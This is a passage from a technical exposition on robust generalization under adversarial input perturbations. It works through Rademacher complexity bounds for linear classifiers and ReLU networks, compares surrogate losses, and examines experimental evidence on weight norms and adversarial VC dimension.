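In the planar example, all clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis, so the scores x₁ + k·x₂ with |k| ≤ K all equal x₁ on the clean data. The clean margin is therefore |x₁| for every k. Since the class reduces to a single function on these inputs, its complexity there is 0.

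If the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, the worst-case margin is |x₁| − ε − ε|k|. The part that depends on k is the same for every example, so in the complexity it multiplies the sum of the signs, T = σ₁ + … + σₙ. If T is negative, the best match has |k| = K. Otherwise it has k = 0. The remaining part, |x₁| − ε, does not depend on k and averages to zero over the signs, which leaves

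Rad_S(M_U) = εK·E[max(0, −T)]/n = εK·E|T|/(2n) ≈ 0.4·εK/√n,

because the average of |T| is close to 0.8√n. For ε = 0.1, K = 20 and n = 100 this is 0.08.

So an attack can give positive complexity to a class that has zero complexity on clean data. However, this class can only match a surplus of minus signs over plus signs in the noise, not any particular pattern of signs.

### Linear classifiers in d dimensions

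Now let the score be ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d. We measure the size of a vector w by its ℓp norm ‖w‖_p, the p-th root of the sum of |w_j|^p. For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute values, for p = 2 the ordinary length, and in the limit p = ∞ the largest absolute value. In an *ℓ∞ attack* of radius ε, the adversary may change every coordinate of x by up to ε.

Such an adversary lowers y⟨w, x⟩ most by moving each coordinate by the full ε, in the direction that hurts. Coordinate j then costs ε|w_j|, so the worst-case margin is

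y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ depends on the predictor but not on the example. Suppose the class contains all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. Writing u for the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ over the sample and v for the average of the signs σᵢ, we get

Rad_S(M_U) = E_σ [ sup over w of ( ⟨w, u⟩ − ε·v·‖w‖₁ ) ].

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound the two parts separately. The first part is the clean complexity, because multiplying random signs by fixed labels leaves them random. For p = 2 and inputs of length at most B, it is at most BW/√n. The second part is positive only if v is negative, and then it is largest for the w with the largest ℓ1 norm. Under the constraint ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the largest ℓ1 norm is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and it is reached when all coordinates have the same size. Since the average of |v| is at most 1/√n and v is negative half the time, the second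 part contributes at most εW·d^(1/q)/(2√n).

Yin and colleagues state this result without the 2 in the denominator, together with a lower bound that matches it up to a constant:

max( Rad_S(M), c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n ) ≤ Rad_S(M_U) ≤ Rad_S(M) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n,

where M is the class of clean margins and c is a constant between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ attack therefore never lowers the complexity of the margins of such a class. For p above 1 it adds a term that grows as a power of the dimension.

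Their proof of the lower bound relies on an equality that can fail when v is positive. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, gave an argument that avoids it. Reversing all the signs changes u to −u and v to −v without affecting the expected value. Replacing w by −w reverses ⟨w, u⟩ but leaves ‖w‖₁ alone. The complexity is therefore the expected supremum of each of these three expressions:

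- ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁
- ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁
- −⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁

The average of two suprema is at least the supremum of the average. Averaging the top two expressions cancels the penalty, so the complexity is at least the clean complexity. Averaging the bottom two cancels ⟨w, u⟩, and the supremum of what is left has expected value at least εW·d^(1/q)/(2√(2n)), so the constant c can be about 0.35.

### A mismatch of norms

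Suppose every input has length 1, the weights satisfy ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the radius is ε = 0.1 and there are d = 10,000 coordinates. The clean complexity is at most 1/√n. Yin and colleagues show that the attack adds at most 0.1·√10,000/√n = 10/√n, so the upper bound becomes 11 times as large. Because both bounds shrink as 1/√n, reaching the same upper bound under attack takes 121 times as many examples.

Awasthi and colleagues' sharper constant lowers these figures to 6 and 36. Their lower bound is about 3.5/√n, so the complexity of the worst-case margins is between about 3.5 and 6 times the clean bound.

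The factor comes from measuring the attack and the weights in different norms. A change of 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates has an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1, but its Euclidean length is 0.1·√10,000 = 10, ten times the length of the input. An attacked input can therefore have length up to 11. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that the linear bound is the clean bound with the size of the adversarial examples in place of the size of the data.

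Most of the increase disappears if the weights are bounded in the dual of the attack's norm. Against an attack that moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1, the penalty is ε‖w‖₂, which is at most 0.1 for every w in the class. The upper bound is then 1.05/√n, and the same guarantee takes about 10% more data. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights has a similar effect under the ℓ∞ attack, since the penalty cannot exceed εW whatever the dimension. The clean complexity of ℓ1-bounded weights depends on d only through a factor of √(2·log(2d)), which is about 4.5 for 10,000 coordinates.

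Awasthi and colleagues proved this in general, for an attack of radius ε in any norm ℓr and weights with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The penalty is now ε times the *dual norm* of w, the ℓs norm with 1/r + 1/s = 1, and

Rad_S(M_U) ≤ Rad_S(M) + (εW/(2√n))·max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

The same factor appears in their lower bound. The factor equals 1 exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, and its values for d = 10,000 are as follows:

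| Attack | Weights bounded in ℓ1 | Weights bounded in ℓ2 | Weights bounded in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Khim and Loh had derived nearly the same bound but drawn a more optimistic conclusion. For inputs of length at most R, they bound the length of w by a constant M₂ and its dual norm by another constant M_q. The complexity is then at most M₂R/√n + εM_q/(2√n), and they describe the attack as adding a term of order 1/√n. The dimension d does not appear in this bound because they treat M_q as a separate constant. If we know only that ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, then under an ℓ∞ attack M_q can be as large as √d·M₂, which gives the dimension-dependent term in Yin and colleagues' bound. The two results therefore differ mainly in which predictors the class includes.

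Khim and Loh also bound the robust risk using a loss computed on clean examples, the *hinge loss*, which is 1 minus the margin, or 0 when the margin exceeds 1. Against an ℓ∞ attack, their bound contains the ordinary hinge loss on the sample plus ε‖w‖₁ times the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. This second term acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, but only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it contribute, so the term is zero if every training example has a worst-case margin of at least 1.

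### Choosing which norm to restrict

The formulas suggest penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the weights during training if one expects an ℓ∞ attack. Yin and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a linear classifier that has one weight vector for each of the ten digits and assigns an input to the class with the highest score. They also proved an upper bound for this multiclass case, with the same factor d^(1/q), but no matching lower bound.

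In each run they drew only 1,000 training images at random, so that the robust generalization gap would be large enough to see. They used adversarial training with the exact worst perturbation of each image, minimizing the robust cross-entropy loss, a smooth loss common in multiclass classification, plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. They made 10 runs for each combination of ε and λ. The gap shrank as λ grew, as the theory predicts. But a smaller gap does not imply a lower robust risk, since a penalty strong enough to force all weights to zero would close the gap and leave a useless classifier.

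They also varied the dimension, with λ = 0, and the gap grew with the dimension. The original images have 784 pixels. For a version with 196 pixels, they replaced each 2 × 2 block with one pixel whose value is the square root of the sum of the four squared values. For a version with 3,136 pixels, they replaced each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 block of pixels of value a/2. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image.

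The larger images contain no new information, but each pixel has half its former value, while the adversary can still change it by ε. For a linear classifier, an attack of radius ε on the enlarged images is therefore equivalent to an attack of radius 2ε on the originals. To compensate for the halved pixels, the four weights in a block must add up to twice the old weight, which doubles the penalty. The experiment thus confirms the explanation by mismatched norms, in which dimension matters because it makes the attack larger relative to the data, and not on its own. A third experiment, on a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST, also found a smaller gap with a larger ℓ1 penalty, although it could only approximate the worst perturbations.

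An ℓ1 restriction is not always the best choice, because the size limit W needed to admit a good predictor may be small in one norm and huge in another. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies this for ℓ∞ attacks, assuming that some weight vector w* classifies every attacked input correctly and setting W to the norm of w*. It compares the bounds for *dense* vectors, in which most of the d entries are of order 1, with those for *k-sparse* vectors, in which only about k entries are. The table gives the sizes of the bounds up to constants and a common factor 1/√n.

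| w* | Inputs | Limit on ‖w‖₁ | Limit on ‖w‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| k-sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

If w* is sparse and the inputs are dense, the ℓ1 limit is better with or without an attack. If w* is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 limit is better even under an ℓ∞ attack. If both are sparse, the better limit depends on the attack radius. With k = 10, d = 10,000 and non-zero entries of size 1, the full formulas show that the ℓ2 limit is better up to a radius of about 0.11 and the ℓ1 limit is better beyond it.

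The choice of norm matters even without an added penalty, because training algorithms tend towards weights that are small in some norm of their own. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for *steepest descent*, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent and coordinate descent. If some linear classifier classifies the whole training sample correctly under attack, robust training with infinitely small steps and an exponential loss approaches the robust classifier with the smallest norm. That norm is ℓ2 for gradient descent and ℓ1 for coordinate descent. In their simulations with Gaussian inputs, the two algorithms had similar generalization gaps without an attack, but gradient descent did worse under an ℓ∞ attack.

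Comparing upper bounds is a weak way to compare algorithms, since one bound may be looser than the other. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) instead derived the exact robust risk in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They assumed Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates and labels determined by a linear rule, possibly with noise. When the strength of each penalty is tuned optimally, ℓ1 beats ℓ2 under an ℓ∞ attack if data are scarce and the radius is large.

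The advantage comes from having fewer inputs that a classifier gets right when clean and wrong when attacked. As n/d goes to zero, the share of such inputs vanishes under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalty. All the classifiers are close to guessing in that limit, however, so there is little accuracy to protect. With as many examples as dimensions, the best norm order falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack radius grows. These results support matching the norm to the attack, but only for strong attacks on small samples of this kind of data.

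### Slow convergence and the possibility of learning

A large complexity shows at most that uniform convergence is slow, which does not make learning impossible. All the linear bounds above shrink as 1/√n, so for any fixed d and ε a large enough sample makes them as small as we like. They also cover every predictor in the class at once, whereas learning requires a guarantee only for the predictor the learner outputs. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound concerns complexity rather than generalization. The complexity does determine the rate of uniform convergence, however, and they argue that in many settings this is also the rate of generalization.

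Even the link between Rademacher complexity and uniform convergence fails for the worst-case margins of linear classifiers. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same at every example, so its sample average equals its mean under D. For every w, ε and d, the sample average of the worst-case margin therefore differs from its mean by exactly as much as for the clean margin. In the ghost-sample proof, the penalty cancels when we subtract the values on one sample from those on the other, and it returns only when we separate the two samples to obtain two copies of the complexity. In the reversed proof, which bounds the largest gap from below, we subtract each function's mean, so the penalty cancels there too.

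With a nonlinear loss the penalty matters again, because it affects where on the loss curve an example falls. With the ramp loss, though, most of the dimension factor still goes away. In the earlier numerical example, inputs and weights have length at most 1, so no clean margin exceeds 1. A weight vector with ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 therefore has no positive worst-case margin, and its robust ramp loss is 1 at every example. Since w = 0 has the same loss, we can discard all such vectors without changing the robust loss class. For the rest the penalty is at most 1, so the derivation above bounds the complexity of their worst-case margins by 1/√n + 1/(2√n) = 1.5/√n, instead of 6/√n.

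This argument works for every ε and d, so with the ramp loss and ℓ2-bounded weights, an ℓ∞ attack raises the complexity bound by at most half. Getting the same guarantee for a given training loss therefore requires at most 2.25 times as much data, rather than 36 or 121 times. Tsilivis and colleagues also use the ramp loss, so the terms with ε in the ℓ2 column of their table shrink in the same way, and the bounds in its last row no longer favour ℓ1 at any radius. Vilucchio and colleagues' exact results do not rely on these bounds.

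The complexities of the margins and the losses differ even more in the planar example. If k may take any value, the complexity of the worst-case margins is infinite for every sample size, yet the robust 0-1 losses are simple enough for RERM to succeed with the 90 examples computed earlier. The contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the losses by that of the margins, but not the reverse. Yin and colleagues mention a proof by Daniel Cullina and co-workers that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers.

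An ℓ∞ attack can leave a linear class with few good predictors or none, and the learner can see this in the training loss. In the numerical example, suppose that all 10,000 coordinates of every input have size 0.01. An adversary with radius 0.1 can set the whole input to zero, so no predictor can be right on both labels. If instead each input has a single non-zero coordinate, always the same one and equal to the label, the predictor that uses only that coordinate keeps a worst-case margin of 0.9.

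## Bounding the measure for neural networks

The bounds for linear classifiers rely on an exact formula for the adversary's best attack, and neural networks have no such formula. Awasthi and colleagues recall that even checking whether a network is robust at a single input is NP-hard. Two 2018 papers, one by Yin and colleagues and one by Khim and Loh, therefore bounded the complexity of substitutes for a network's robust loss. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the complexity of the robust loss itself, for networks of any depth. This bound is valid but very loose. For the 110-weight network worked out below, it is far above 1, while one of the 2018 substitutes gives a useful guarantee.

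A network with l layers computes

f(x) = W_l ρ(W_{l−1} ρ(… ρ(W₁x) …)),

where each W_j is a matrix of weights and ρ acts on each coordinate separately. The most common choice of ρ is the ReLU, ρ(t) = max(0, t). The *Frobenius norm* of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The hypothesis class consists of all networks of a given shape whose j-th matrix has Frobenius norm at most M_j. The width h is the largest number of coordinates in any layer, including the input.

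### A sample that changes with the network

One standard proof for clean data removes the layers one at a time, starting with the last. Let g be the part of the network before the last activation. For given random signs, the best last layer contributes at most M_l times the length of the vector (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(g(xᵢ)). A version of the contraction lemma then removes ρ at the cost of a factor 2. This leaves the complexity of networks with one layer fewer on the same sample:

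Rad_S(l layers) ≤ 2M_l · Rad_S(l − 1 layers).

Repeating the step until only the linear first layer remains gives a bound of order B·2ˡ·∏M_j/√n for inputs of length at most B. Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir later reduced the factor 2ˡ to √l, and neither bound depends on the network's width.

This argument needs the same inputs before and after we remove a layer, but under attack the inputs depend on all the layers. Consider a network with a single input x and two hidden neurons,

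f(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x).

Suppose the clean input is 0, its label is +1, and the adversary can move it by up to 0.1. If the last-layer weights are a = −1 and b = 0, the adversary moves the input to 0.1. If they are a = 0 and b = −1, it moves the input to −0.1. The hidden layer is the same in both networks, so the attacked input changes only because the last layer does. If we remove the last layer, the attacked inputs we keep still depend on its weights.

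The other standard proof uses *covering numbers*. A ζ-cover of a function class is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class is within ζ of one of them, measured by root-mean-square difference on the sample. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. A finite class has low Rademacher complexity unless it is very large, so a class with small covers also has low complexity. Dudley's integral inequality combines covers at all scales ζ into one bound.

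For clean data, Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky built such a cover layer by layer. They covered the possible outputs of the first layer on the sample, used each representative output as the fixed input to the second layer, and continued through the network. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons this fails under attack. First, two nearby networks have different worst-case inputs, so we cannot compare them by evaluating both on one sample. Second, the input to each layer depends on the weights of later layers, which the construction has not yet reached.

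### Substitutes for the robust loss

Khim and Loh kept the layer-by-layer proof by giving the adversary more freedom. Their *tree transform* lets it choose a separate perturbation for every path from the first hidden layer to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron receives its own perturbed copy of the input. The real adversary must use the same perturbation for all neurons, so the transformed network's loss is at least the robust loss.

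The extra freedom can make the transformed loss larger than the real adversarial loss. With a = b = −1, the network above computes −|x|, and the real adversary can lower its score at 0 to −0.1. The tree transform gives −0.2, because it lets one neuron receive 0.1 while the other receives −0.1.

In return, the attack now has a formula. It shifts the input of each first-layer neuron by ε times the dual norm of that neuron's incoming weights, as for a linear classifier. The training inputs themselves stay fixed, and the layers can again be removed one by one. Khim and Loh obtained

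Rad_S(transformed class) ≤ (B·F + ε·A)·(α₂ ⋯ α_l)·(√(2(l − 1)·log 2) + 1)/√n.

Here F bounds the Frobenius norm of the first layer's weights, and A bounds the dual norm of any first-layer neuron's weights. For each later layer, α_j bounds the ℓ1 norm of the weights entering any one neuron.

Yin and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer under an ℓ∞ attack, using a relaxation that Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang had developed. How far an attack can lower the margin depends on which hidden neurons are active and which direction each input coordinate moves. Searching all combinations takes exponential time. The relaxation replaces this search with a *semidefinite program*, a maximization over a set of matrices that takes polynomial time. Its maximum is at least as large as the true drop in the margin.

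This gives a penalty that depends on the weights but not on the example, like the term ε‖w‖₁ for linear classifiers. Subtracting the penalty from the clean margin and applying the ramp loss gives a surrogate that is never below the robust 0-1 loss. Yin and colleagues proved that the attack adds a term of order ε·b₁·b₂/√n to the complexity of this surrogate, where b₁ bounds the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights and b₂ bounds the second layer. The added term contains no power of the input dimension, although b₁ may be large for a network with many inputs.

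Qingyi Gao and Xiao Wang (2021) instead used the loss after a one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss at the clean input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Xiao and colleagues report that the resulting bound requires the gradient to have at least some length κ at every input. Since κ is in the denominator, the bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

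The one-step attack also tests only one point of U(x), so its loss can be lower than the robust loss but never higher. Suppose the score is |x| − 0.02, the clean input is 0.05, its label is +1 and ε is 0.1. The one-step attack moves the input to −0.05, where the score is still 0.03 and the prediction is still right. Moving the input to 0 instead would lower the score to −0.02 and make the prediction wrong.

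Awasthi and colleagues bounded the adversarial Rademacher complexity itself for networks with one hidden layer. In the form that Xiao and colleagues quote, the bound is of order

(B + ε)·√(h₁d)·√(log n)·M₁M₂/√n

for h₁ hidden neurons and d input coordinates.

| Method | Networks covered | Loss compared with the robust loss | Bounds the robust risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transform (Khim and Loh) | any depth | never lower | yes |
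| Semidefinite relaxation (Yin and colleagues) | one hidden layer, ReLU, ℓ∞ attack | never lower | yes |
| One-step attack (Gao and Wang) | several layers | never higher | no |
| Direct analysis (Awasthi and colleagues) | one hidden layer | the same | yes |
| Direct analysis (Xiao and colleagues) | any depth | the same | yes |

### Can a surrogate bound the robust gap?

Xiao and colleagues object that surrogate losses "cannot bound the robust generalization gap". We can test this claim on the surrogate of Yin and colleagues, which is never below the robust 0-1 loss. The robust risk is therefore at most the expected surrogate loss, so the classical bound for the surrogate class, with the average surrogate loss as its training term, also bounds the robust risk.

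To bound the gap, we subtract the average robust loss on the sample from both sides. The right-hand side then includes the average surrogate loss minus the average robust loss, which need not shrink as n grows. If the surrogate loss averages 0.30 on the sample and the robust loss averages 0.10, the resulting bound on the gap is at least 0.20, however many examples we collect.

The objection is therefore correct that a surrogate bound may never show that the gap vanishes, but it is wrong if it means that the surrogate gives no guarantee about robust risk or no bound on the gap. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the tree transform bounds the robust risk. The objection holds in full for the one-step attack, since even knowing the expected one-step loss exactly would not bound the robust risk.

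A surrogate also makes the bound easier to evaluate. The direct bound requires the average robust loss on the training sample, which is hard to compute for a network. Researchers usually estimate it with an attack that may miss successful perturbations, so the estimate can be too low. The semidefinite surrogate can be computed to within numerical error, so the guarantee uses only known quantities.

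### One input for comparing two networks

Xiao and colleagues solve the problem of comparing two networks with what they call an *intermediate adversarial example*. Let h₁ and h₂ be the losses of two networks as functions of the input, for a fixed label y. Write h̃₁ and h̃₂ for their largest values in U(x). The lemma states that some point x̄ in U(x) satisfies

|h̃₁ − h̃₂| ≤ |h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄)|.

To prove it, suppose that h̃₁ is larger, and let x̄ be the worst point for the first network. Then h̃₁ = h₁(x̄), while h̃₂ is at least h₂(x̄) because it is a maximum over U(x). Subtracting gives the inequality. If h̃₂ is larger, we use the worst point for the second network instead. The proof requires only that the maxima exist, which they do for continuous losses and the usual perturbation sets, so we don't need a formula for x̄.

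For a linear score wx with a single input, the lemma gives a cover. If |x| is at most B and two weights differ by at most δ, their clean scores differ by at most δB. Under attack, |x̄| can be as large as B + ε, so the worst-case margins differ by at most δ(B + ε). With weights between −1 and 1, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and target accuracy ζ = 0.1, about 10 evenly spaced weights cover the clean class and about 11 cover the attacked class.

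For deep networks, x̄ still changes with the pair of networks being compared. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover the weight matrices instead of the outputs of each layer. For each layer, they choose a finite set of matrices such that every permitted W_j is within δ_j of one of them in Frobenius norm. If W_j has m entries, the set needs at most (3M_j/δ_j)ᵐ matrices.

They then replace the network's matrices with their representatives one layer at a time. Take any input z of length at most B + ε. Multiplying by a permitted matrix stretches a vector by at most the limit M_k for that layer, and the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Replacing layer j therefore changes the output at z by at most

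(B + ε)·δ_j·(product of all M_k except M_j).

Adding these changes over all layers bounds the total difference between the original network and its representative. Since this bound holds for every z of the permitted length, it also holds at x̄. This argument, the *layer-wise induction* of Xiao and colleagues, does not require knowing the input to each layer in advance.

The price is that the size of the cover grows with the number of weights. Let P be the total number of weights in the network and s the steepest slope of the loss. For ReLU networks and a Euclidean attack of radius ε, Dudley's integral leads to

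Rad_S(L_U) ≤ (24s/√n)·(B + ε)·√(P·log(3l))·M₁M₂ ⋯ M_l.

Because P is at most l·h², this bound is of order (B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)·∏M_j/√n for a loss with slope at most 1. With one hidden layer, it is smaller than the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of order √(log n), which is about 3.3 for 50,000 examples. A similar bound holds for classification into K classes. That bound has no separate factor of K, but each class adds an output neuron and therefore more weights.

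Even with no attack (ε = 0), the bound contains the width h, unlike the bound of Golowich and colleagues for clean data. This factor therefore comes from covering the weights, and does not show that attacks make wide networks harder to learn.

### Where the input dimension enters

The input dimension d appears in the bound in two ways. The first layer has h₁·d weights, and these are part of P whichever norm the attack uses. The second way depends on the attack. The proof measures attacked inputs by their Euclidean length, while Xiao and colleagues measure B and ε in the norm of the attack. For an ℓp attack, the conversion costs a factor

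max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

This factor is 1 for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and √d for an ℓ∞ attack, reflecting the same mismatch of norms as for linear classifiers. For an ℓ∞ attack on colour images with 3,072 pixel values, it is about 55. Xiao and colleagues omit the factor from the short form of the result in their introduction because that form assumes p ≤ 2.

They also prove a version in which M_j limits the ℓ1 norm of the weights entering each neuron. This version has no conversion factor for any attack norm, but P still includes the first layer's h₁·d weights.

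Yin and colleagues had proved a lower bound for ℓ∞ attacks on ReLU networks. They limited the product of the *spectral norms* of the layers, where the spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. If this product is at most r and every input has length B, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least

c·r·(B + ε√d)/√n

for some constant c. The proof finds linear classifiers inside the class of networks. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce any linear score, because t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). The class therefore contains all linear scores with weight vectors of length at most r/2, and the linear lower bound applies to them.

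This lower bound is consistent with the short form of the upper bound because the two concern different attacks. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the full upper bound also contains √d. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for their own class, using the identity as the activation function, which makes the network a linear classifier. Their theorem states its order as (B + ε)·∏M_j/√n, but the proof retains the same conversion factor and therefore gives √d for ℓ∞ attacks. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a constant times √(P·log(3l)), so it is unknown how much the complexity depends on width and depth.

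Both lower bounds concern worst-case margins, and their proofs use only the linear members of the class. As shown earlier, the ramp loss removes most of the dimension factor for linear classifiers, so these proofs do not show that the robust losses of networks have complexity of order √d.

### A network with 110 weights

A small example shows how large these bounds are in practice. The network has 10 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU neurons and one output, for a total of 110 weights. Both layers have Frobenius norm at most 2, every input has length at most 1, and the adversary can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. We use 100,000 training examples and the ramp loss with γ = 1, which has slope at most 1.

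The bound of Xiao and colleagues on the complexity is

24·1.1·√(110·log 6)·4/√100,000 ≈ 4.7.

The risk bound contains twice this value, about 9.4. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a generalization gap above 1, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it rules out nothing. Bringing the complexity term below 1 would take about 8.8 million examples, or some 80,000 per weight.

The tree transform does much better here. The ten weights entering the output neuron have a Euclidean length of at most 2, so their ℓ1 norm is at most 2√10, or about 6.3. Khim and Loh's bound is then

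(2 + 0.1·2)·6.3·(√(2·log 2) + 1)/√100,000 ≈ 0.096,

and twice this is about 0.19.

This guarantee uses the transformed network's loss on the sample, so we must also check how pessimistic the transform is. For each hidden neuron, the attack can change the output by at most 0.1 times the length of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most 0.1·2·2 = 0.4. The transformed margin is therefore below 1 only if the clean margin is below 1.4. With probability at least 95%, the robust risk is at most

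(share of training examples with clean margin below 1.4) + about 0.20.

If the data are well separated, networks in this class can reach margins of up to 2 on both labels, so the surrogate bound, unlike the direct bound, can give an informative guarantee.

The better result comes from the method of proof, since not every surrogate bound is this small. In Yin and colleagues' theorem for the semidefinite surrogate, the part of the bound that does not depend on the attack already exceeds 70 for a network of this size with spectral norms up to 2 and inputs of length 1. That part comes from Bartlett and colleagues' covering argument for clean inputs, which has large constants and logarithmic factors.

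The tree transform loses its advantage as networks get deeper. If we know only the Frobenius norms, each α_j can be as large as √h·M_j, so their product can grow as h^((l − 1)/2). For a network with ten layers, ten neurons in each hidden layer and one output, Khim and Loh's bound can be about 100 times as large as that of Xiao and colleagues, and both bounds are vacuous for any ordinary sample size.

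### Weight norms in trained networks

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the product of weight norms in their bound is related to the robust gap in practice. They trained 88 VGG networks, which are convolutional image classifiers with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For adversarial training, they used an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 8/255 of the pixel range. The attack took 20 gradient steps during training and 40 during testing.

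For each network, they divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin that 5% of the training examples fell below. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on attacked examples. The ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training than after standard training.

The errors of the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
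|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The gap in the second row is zero because the network fails completely on both training and test images. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two clean gaps to larger weight norms after adversarial training. They attribute the difference between the adversarially trained network's clean and robust gaps to the remaining factors in the bounds, which are larger under attack.

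The second explanation is weak. The clean and adversarial gaps belong to the same network, so the weights cannot account for the difference. Xiao and colleagues compare a clean bound without a width factor to an adversarial bound that has one, but that factor comes from the proof. If we apply their theorem to both cases, the attack changes only B to B + ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this raises the bound by about 3%, while the measured gap more than doubles.

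The evidence on weight norms is better, but it is still a correlation. When Xiao and colleagues added an L2 penalty on the weights, known as *weight decay*, both the norms and the robust gap shrank. Stronger penalties also raised the training error, which limits how large the gap can be. At the strongest setting in their detailed comparison, training and test error both reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The smallest norm value they found after adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², compared with 1.90 × 10¹² after standard training. They hypothesize that networks with small weights cannot fit attacked training images, but say that this needs larger experiments.

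They acknowledge that their bounds for these networks exceed 10⁹. Bounds this large give no guarantee, so only comparisons between networks can be of interest.

### What a large robust gap implies

Better constants alone would not make such a bound informative for the network in the table. The classical inequality also works in the other direction. If a class that we fixed before seeing the data contains a predictor with a large robust gap, the robust loss class must have a large complexity:

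Rad_S(L_U) ≥ ½·(robust gap − 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))).

For the adversarially trained network, the gap is 0.589 and n is 50,000. With δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018, so the complexity is at least about 0.29, assuming the attack found nearly all the successful perturbations of the training images. The largest possible value for losses between 0 and 1 is 0.5, which a class reaches if it can match every pattern of signs. So no uniform bound for any such class can guarantee a robust gap below about 59%, even if we compute the complexity exactly.

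There is also a link between high robust complexity and how sharply a predictor's score changes. Suppose that no predictor in the class changes its score by more than K when an input moves within its perturbation set. Each worst-case margin then equals the clean margin minus some amount between 0 and K. At best, that amount is K wherever the random sign is −1 and 0 elsewhere, which adds K/2 on average:

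Rad_S(M_U) ≤ Rad_S(M) + K/2.

If the worst-case margins of a class are much more complex than its clean margins, some of its predictors must have scores that change sharply near the clean inputs.

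## A class that is simple on clean data and infinitely complex under attack

Limits on a predictor's weights restrict how sharply its score can change near the clean inputs. But the 0-1 loss depends only on labels, and a label can flip at a single point, so the norm-based bounds don't limit how much an attack can increase complexity under this loss. Montasser and colleagues proved that the increase can be infinite by building a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust loss class has infinite VC dimension. No proper learner, including RERM, can learn this class robustly.

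### Shattering under attack

The robust loss class shatters a set of labelled examples if, for every subset, some predictor in H has robust loss 1 on that subset and 0 on the rest. Without an adversary, the class has the same VC dimension as H, because a loss of 1 at (x, y) means that the predictor outputs −y at x. If the robust loss class has finite VC dimension, RERM learns H robustly with a number of examples proportional to that dimension.

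Daniel Cullina, Arjun Nitin Bhagoji and Prateek Mittal studied this quantity in 2018 as the *adversarial VC dimension*. They proved that for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary) in d dimensions, it equals the ordinary VC dimension, d + 1, when the attack stays within a norm ball. For other classes it can be larger or smaller than the ordinary dimension. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) uses the halfspace theorem to show that linear predictors stay easy to learn under ℓp attacks.

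A short argument shows why halfspaces gain nothing. Let h(x) be the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b, and count a point on the boundary as an error. The predictor has no robust loss at (x, y) exactly when

y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) > t,

where t is the attack radius times the dual norm of w, and so is never negative. The left side is the inner product of (w, b) with the vector u = (yx, y), which has d + 1 coordinates.

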